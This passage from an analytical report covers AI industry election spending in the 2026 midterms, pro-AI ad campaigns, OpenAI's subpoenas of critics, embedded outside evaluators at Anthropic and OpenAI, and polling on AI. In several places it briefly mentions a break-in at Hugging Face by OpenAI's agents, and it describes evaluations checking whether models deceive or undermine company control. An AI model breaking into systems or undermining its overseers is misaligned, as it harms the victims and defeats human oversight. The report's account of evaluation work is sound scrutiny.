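Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future in the closest races lost. Public First's own losses make it hard to fully accept its description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In the primaries, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won by July, according to a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Leading the Future has allies from both parties in the new Congress, although many of them were already members. Sam Altman, whose colleague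 Brockman is among the network's largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Before the vote, the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance law, argued in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that large donors drown out voters and tend to get the policies they pay for. The November losses don't refute this, because a donor may gain access to the winners in safe seats without changing any result.

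### Why wins do not measure influence

White found that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group could expect similar results even if its money had no effect. For example, a group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance should expect to win 43 of the 50 races, a success rate of 86%.

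Losses are equally hard to interpret, because groups also spend on allies who are in trouble. In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) attributes Graham's unusually large support to the industry's desperation to keep its friends, and says she wasn't an outstanding champion of AI. If a group backs weak candidates, its money will seem to cause defeats. It is more useful to compare a candidate's result with what was expected before the spending began, or with the results of similar candidates who got no money.

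*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) tests persuasion more directly by combining 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone. The best estimate of the average effect on how people voted in general elections was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes changed people's minds, but the change had usually faded by election day. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

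Most of those experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, and very few tested television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared areas that received different amounts of advertising. It found that television ads win votes, and win more in lower-level races than in presidential ones. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would provide, because campaigns choose where to advertise.

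Judging by this research, AI groups were right to concentrate on primaries, where the two main networks spent $50.7 million. The race they most likely decided is the North Carolina primary in which Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic member of Congress. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that she finished the night little more than 1,000 votes ahead, with a recount to come. The advertising would account for that lead if it won over about 500 people who would otherwise have voted for her closest rival. That is quite plausible, though expensive at roughly $3,200 a vote.

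### Whether the spending frightened lawmakers

Deterrence could work even if the advertisements persuade few voters. Suppose a representative thinks that sponsoring a strict AI bill carries a 10% risk of a $5 million advertising campaign against them, and that the campaign would cut their chance of re-election by 5 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower that chance by an average of half a point, which is small but may be enough to make a politician drop a bill that few voters would have noticed.

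Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". In his account, Leading the Future warns lawmakers against writing AI rules without the industry, and Public First promises to support those who do. The two signals partly cancel out, because lawmakers could see from the Bores race that an $8 million attack can attract $15 million in help.

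Leading the Future spent roughly $8.2 million opposing candidates, all of it against Bores. An article republished by Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, cites a person familiar with the network's strategy who thought it was unlikely to run another such campaign. The network could still do so. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network had $34 million in hand shortly before the election.

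Lawmakers have shown little sign so far of fearing this spending. A month after Bores lost, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. American Mission had spent $260,000 supporting Obernolte in May, but he still proposed new duties for developers, although the bill also contains a national standard of the general kind the network wants. Democrats are now preparing many more AI bills.

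Introduced bills are incomplete evidence, because nobody records the ones lawmakers were too nervous to write. A better test would compare members who face difficult primaries with those who don't, to see whether the first group became less willing to sponsor AI bills after June 2026.

### Whether the spending caused a backlash

Graham's race is the clearest case of AI money becoming a campaign issue. She joined the Senate in July, taking the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and said in an August debate that the country needed to build data centres. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. A group supporting Democrats said in an advertisement that data centres were paying for Graham's campaign. South Carolina usually elects Republicans comfortably, but a poll a week before the vote showed the candidates tied, and Andrews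 won.

The AI money gave Andrews something to attack, but Graham had other problems. She was new to the job, and Andrews also campaigned on the cost of living, healthcare and an unpopular war. Democrats did well across the country, and *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) calls the result a sweeping win.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were AI "boosters". This is weak evidence that AI policy affected the results unless boosters lost more often than other Republicans in similar districts. If 80% of Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, about 12 of 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if voters ignored AI.

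Ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think of data centres because they don't involve candidates or party labels. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures that night. But people can oppose a data centre without caring who pays for a candidate's advertising, so these votes don't show a backlash against the super PACs.

A few politicians gained from attacking AI companies' election spending, or at least were not hurt by it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill and criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state Senate. He won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

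Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had avoided contested races in the autumn because they realised how unpopular AI had become. That would fit Culpepper's theory that business loses power when the public pays attention. The networks also had another reason to hold back, since party loyalty decides most general elections and their money was likely to achieve more in primaries. Leading the Future spent heavily on Graham in one of the most closely watched Senate races of the autumn, which suggests that fear of publicity was not its only consideration.

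## Public-relations campaigns and public opinion

AI companies and their allies also try to change what voters and officials think about AI. Their election ads may help candidates win, but they are unlikely to change anyone's view of AI. NBC News found that early ads from AI-funded groups in the 2026 primaries dealt with subjects such as immigration enforcement, Donald Trump and healthcare.

### Half a million supporters at a dollar each

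Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, runs ads about policies rather than candidates. When the nonprofit launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would promote federal regulation over state laws. A month later, the two groups began a $10 million campaign of television, digital and social media ads, with 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices planned for the first week, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing uniform national policy* (2025). The budget was about four cents per American adult, so the campaign was better suited to influencing Congress than to changing public opinion.

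By February 2026 the group had a list of 500,000 "grassroots advocates", some of whom called or wrote to Congress, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that ads used to collect sign-ups had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by early March. If all the sign-ups came from those ads, each cost about a dollar.

The list is weak evidence of what its members want. In some ads, the group called on Congress to act, which supporters of strict rules could also want, but its template for letters to legislators contained a request to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

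A list like this can still impress politicians. Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that Coinbase created, graded candidates on cryptocurrency policy and organised supporters to contact Congress. Transformer argues that this made a few executives' demands look like those of ordinary voters. Chris Lehane, whom many credit with designing the strategy, now runs global affairs at OpenAI.

Anthropic has funded advocacy on the other side by giving $40 million to Public First Action. The group presents its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech", but Transformer pointed out that its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, which was then worth $380 billion.

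### China, jobs and electricity bills

In its recruitment ads, Build American AI asked people to help American companies "beat China" and to keep AI jobs in the country. The billionaires who fund pro-AI super PACs also say they want to stop the United States from losing to China, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*.

The argument that US regulation would help China has some basis. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient rules may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. How much a US law would help China depends on whether the law delays releases or only makes developers publish safety plans. Some supporters of regulation also use the argument, including Amodei when he opposes a general pause.

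In August 2026, Build American AI, which had about $50 million in cash, announced a campaign to promote data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group wanted companies to pay for what they consume, as Texas Governor Greg Abbott had proposed, and said construction "must benefit communities first".

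A developer can pay its own costs, such as the cost of its power lines, and still raise its neighbours' electricity bills. If its demand raises the regional price of electricity by one cent per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays $9 more a month. Residents can't easily tell how much of a higher bill comes from a data centre, so they have trouble checking whether the industry has kept its promises.

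### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the subpoenas too broad and said they looked like intimidation.

One of the seven was Encode, which supported California's SB 53 and had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for its communications with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said there were none (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #15*). OpenAI also subpoenaed Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*).

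Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. He said it was looking for conflicts of interest and links to its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to align it with other standards.

Kwon's explanation is fairly convincing for Encode, which had taken a side in the Musk case. It is less convincing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that says it has never spoken to Musk or taken his money. The group's leader said insurers refused to cover it because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. A subpoena can therefore harm a small organisation that has nothing to hand over.

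The subpoenas don't seem to have helped OpenAI politically. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, and the groups' complaints brought the company bad publicity. But if other critics kept quiet to avoid a subpoena, outsiders would probably never know.

### Outside evaluators and what they can publish

A company that invites outsiders to check its safety work can reduce risk and protect its reputation at the same time. Its motives are hard to establish, so the terms of its agreement with the reviewers are better evidence of how much independence it allows them.

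In September 2026, when the public was already worried about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to be accountable to the public but couldn't publish information that would help malicious users or competitors.

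Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's six researchers have company laptops and office space. METR decides what to publish. Anthropic can't veto a report but can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for a report on this subject, but the redactions mean that readers must largely take METR's conclusions on trust.

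In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which was an awkward finding for Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. The public learned how uncertain Anthropic was only because outsiders had read the private version.

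Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that it shares a building with staff from AI companies. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic except what the company chooses to give it. The November findings suggest that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic, but they don't answer this objection.

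OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in a large training run, and Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

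Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which are stricter than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research |
| What the company can have removed | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
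| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
| Publishing what employees say | No special restriction announced | Only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Commenting on removals | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |

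OpenAI's programme also includes disclosure periods before publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but falls well short of what Sam Altman promised in September.

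### What polls show

Americans became more worried about AI before the current campaigns began. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025. The increase came just after ChatGPT's release and two years before Leading the Future started.

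Most voters also want binding rules. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

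A poll's result can depend heavily on the options it offers. In the same survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the institute also offered standards as an alternative. 6% wanted to allow data centres without any AI rules. Many people who support a ban may therefore accept a regulated project, which is roughly what the industry hopes when it promises to pay its own costs.

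Different answer options may also explain why poll results differ on how unpopular data centres are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% were opposed. Among Annenberg's respondents who took a side, 70% were also opposed, so the two results may be closer than they look.

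It is unclear how much trust in AI companies affects public support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. If the second result is right, a company could improve its reputation without reducing public support for regulation.

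### Whether the campaigns changed minds

Voters can't rely on their party to tell them what to think about AI, just as they couldn't in the primaries that Kalla and Broockman studied, so messages about AI may be more persuasive than most political advertising. AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, as Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note in introducing a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

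In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI on small groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most effective story with both sides started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. The tests had no comparison group, so they don't show how far the story changed anyone's opinion.

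In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The experiments measured opinions soon after people read the material, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

There is little sign that the industry's advertising made AI more popular. Voters rejected data centres in nearly all of November's ballot measures, about two months after Build American AI announced its campaign to promote them. The advertising may still have reduced the opposition slightly. Two polls the size of the AI Policy Institute's can reliably detect only changes of about 6 percentage points or more, so a 3-point effect from the advertising could easily go unnoticed.

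Attacking a critic can also make the critic better known. Calvin told Axios that Alex Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future began campaigning against him. Calvin supports stricter rules, and heavy spending in Bores's favor also helped him, so the attacks may explain only part of his rise.

### Whether officials followed opinion

Public opinion seems to affect officials most when the issue is local and easy to understand. By late August 2026, Governor Abbott, a Republican, was criticising data centres, requiring companies to pay their own infrastructure costs, and pausing new grid approvals until an audit was complete. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voter anger over data centres then helped Democrats in some of November's races. Those results give other politicians a reason to follow Abbott.

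Some officials changed their views before any large campaign. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials moved towards majority support for AI regulation between 2022 and 2023. The officials may have been following voters, or both may have been reacting to ChatGPT.

Most Americans have favoured AI regulation for years, but Congress has not passed a general AI law. President Trump tried to override state laws by executive order in December 2025, although few voters wanted to stop states from acting. Republican members of Congress may care more about their party's primary voters than about the general public. Verasight found that 71% of primary voters wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 59% of confirmed general-election voters and 50% of non-voters. These figures combine both parties, so they don't show how much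 pressure Republicans face from their own primary voters.

### Whether warnings bring scrutiny on the company that gives them

Companies that warn about their own technology give officials a reason to restrict it. Critics used Anthropic's warnings about Mythos to defend the Commerce Department's order. The company's openness to evaluators had a similar effect in November. NPR reported that METR's findings caused concern about AI building more powerful AI, and that some people in the field were calling for new rules against it.

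But warnings don't always have this effect. Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman asked for in 2023. The state lawsuits against OpenAI concern alleged harm to users and the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms.

Harmful incidents therefore seem to bring more legal trouble than warnings do, although two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are too small a sample to be sure. Incidents can also be more useful to campaigners. The story that worked best in Engagious's tests used OpenAI's break-in, which the company had never meant to publicise as a warning, to link today's problems to future catastrophes.
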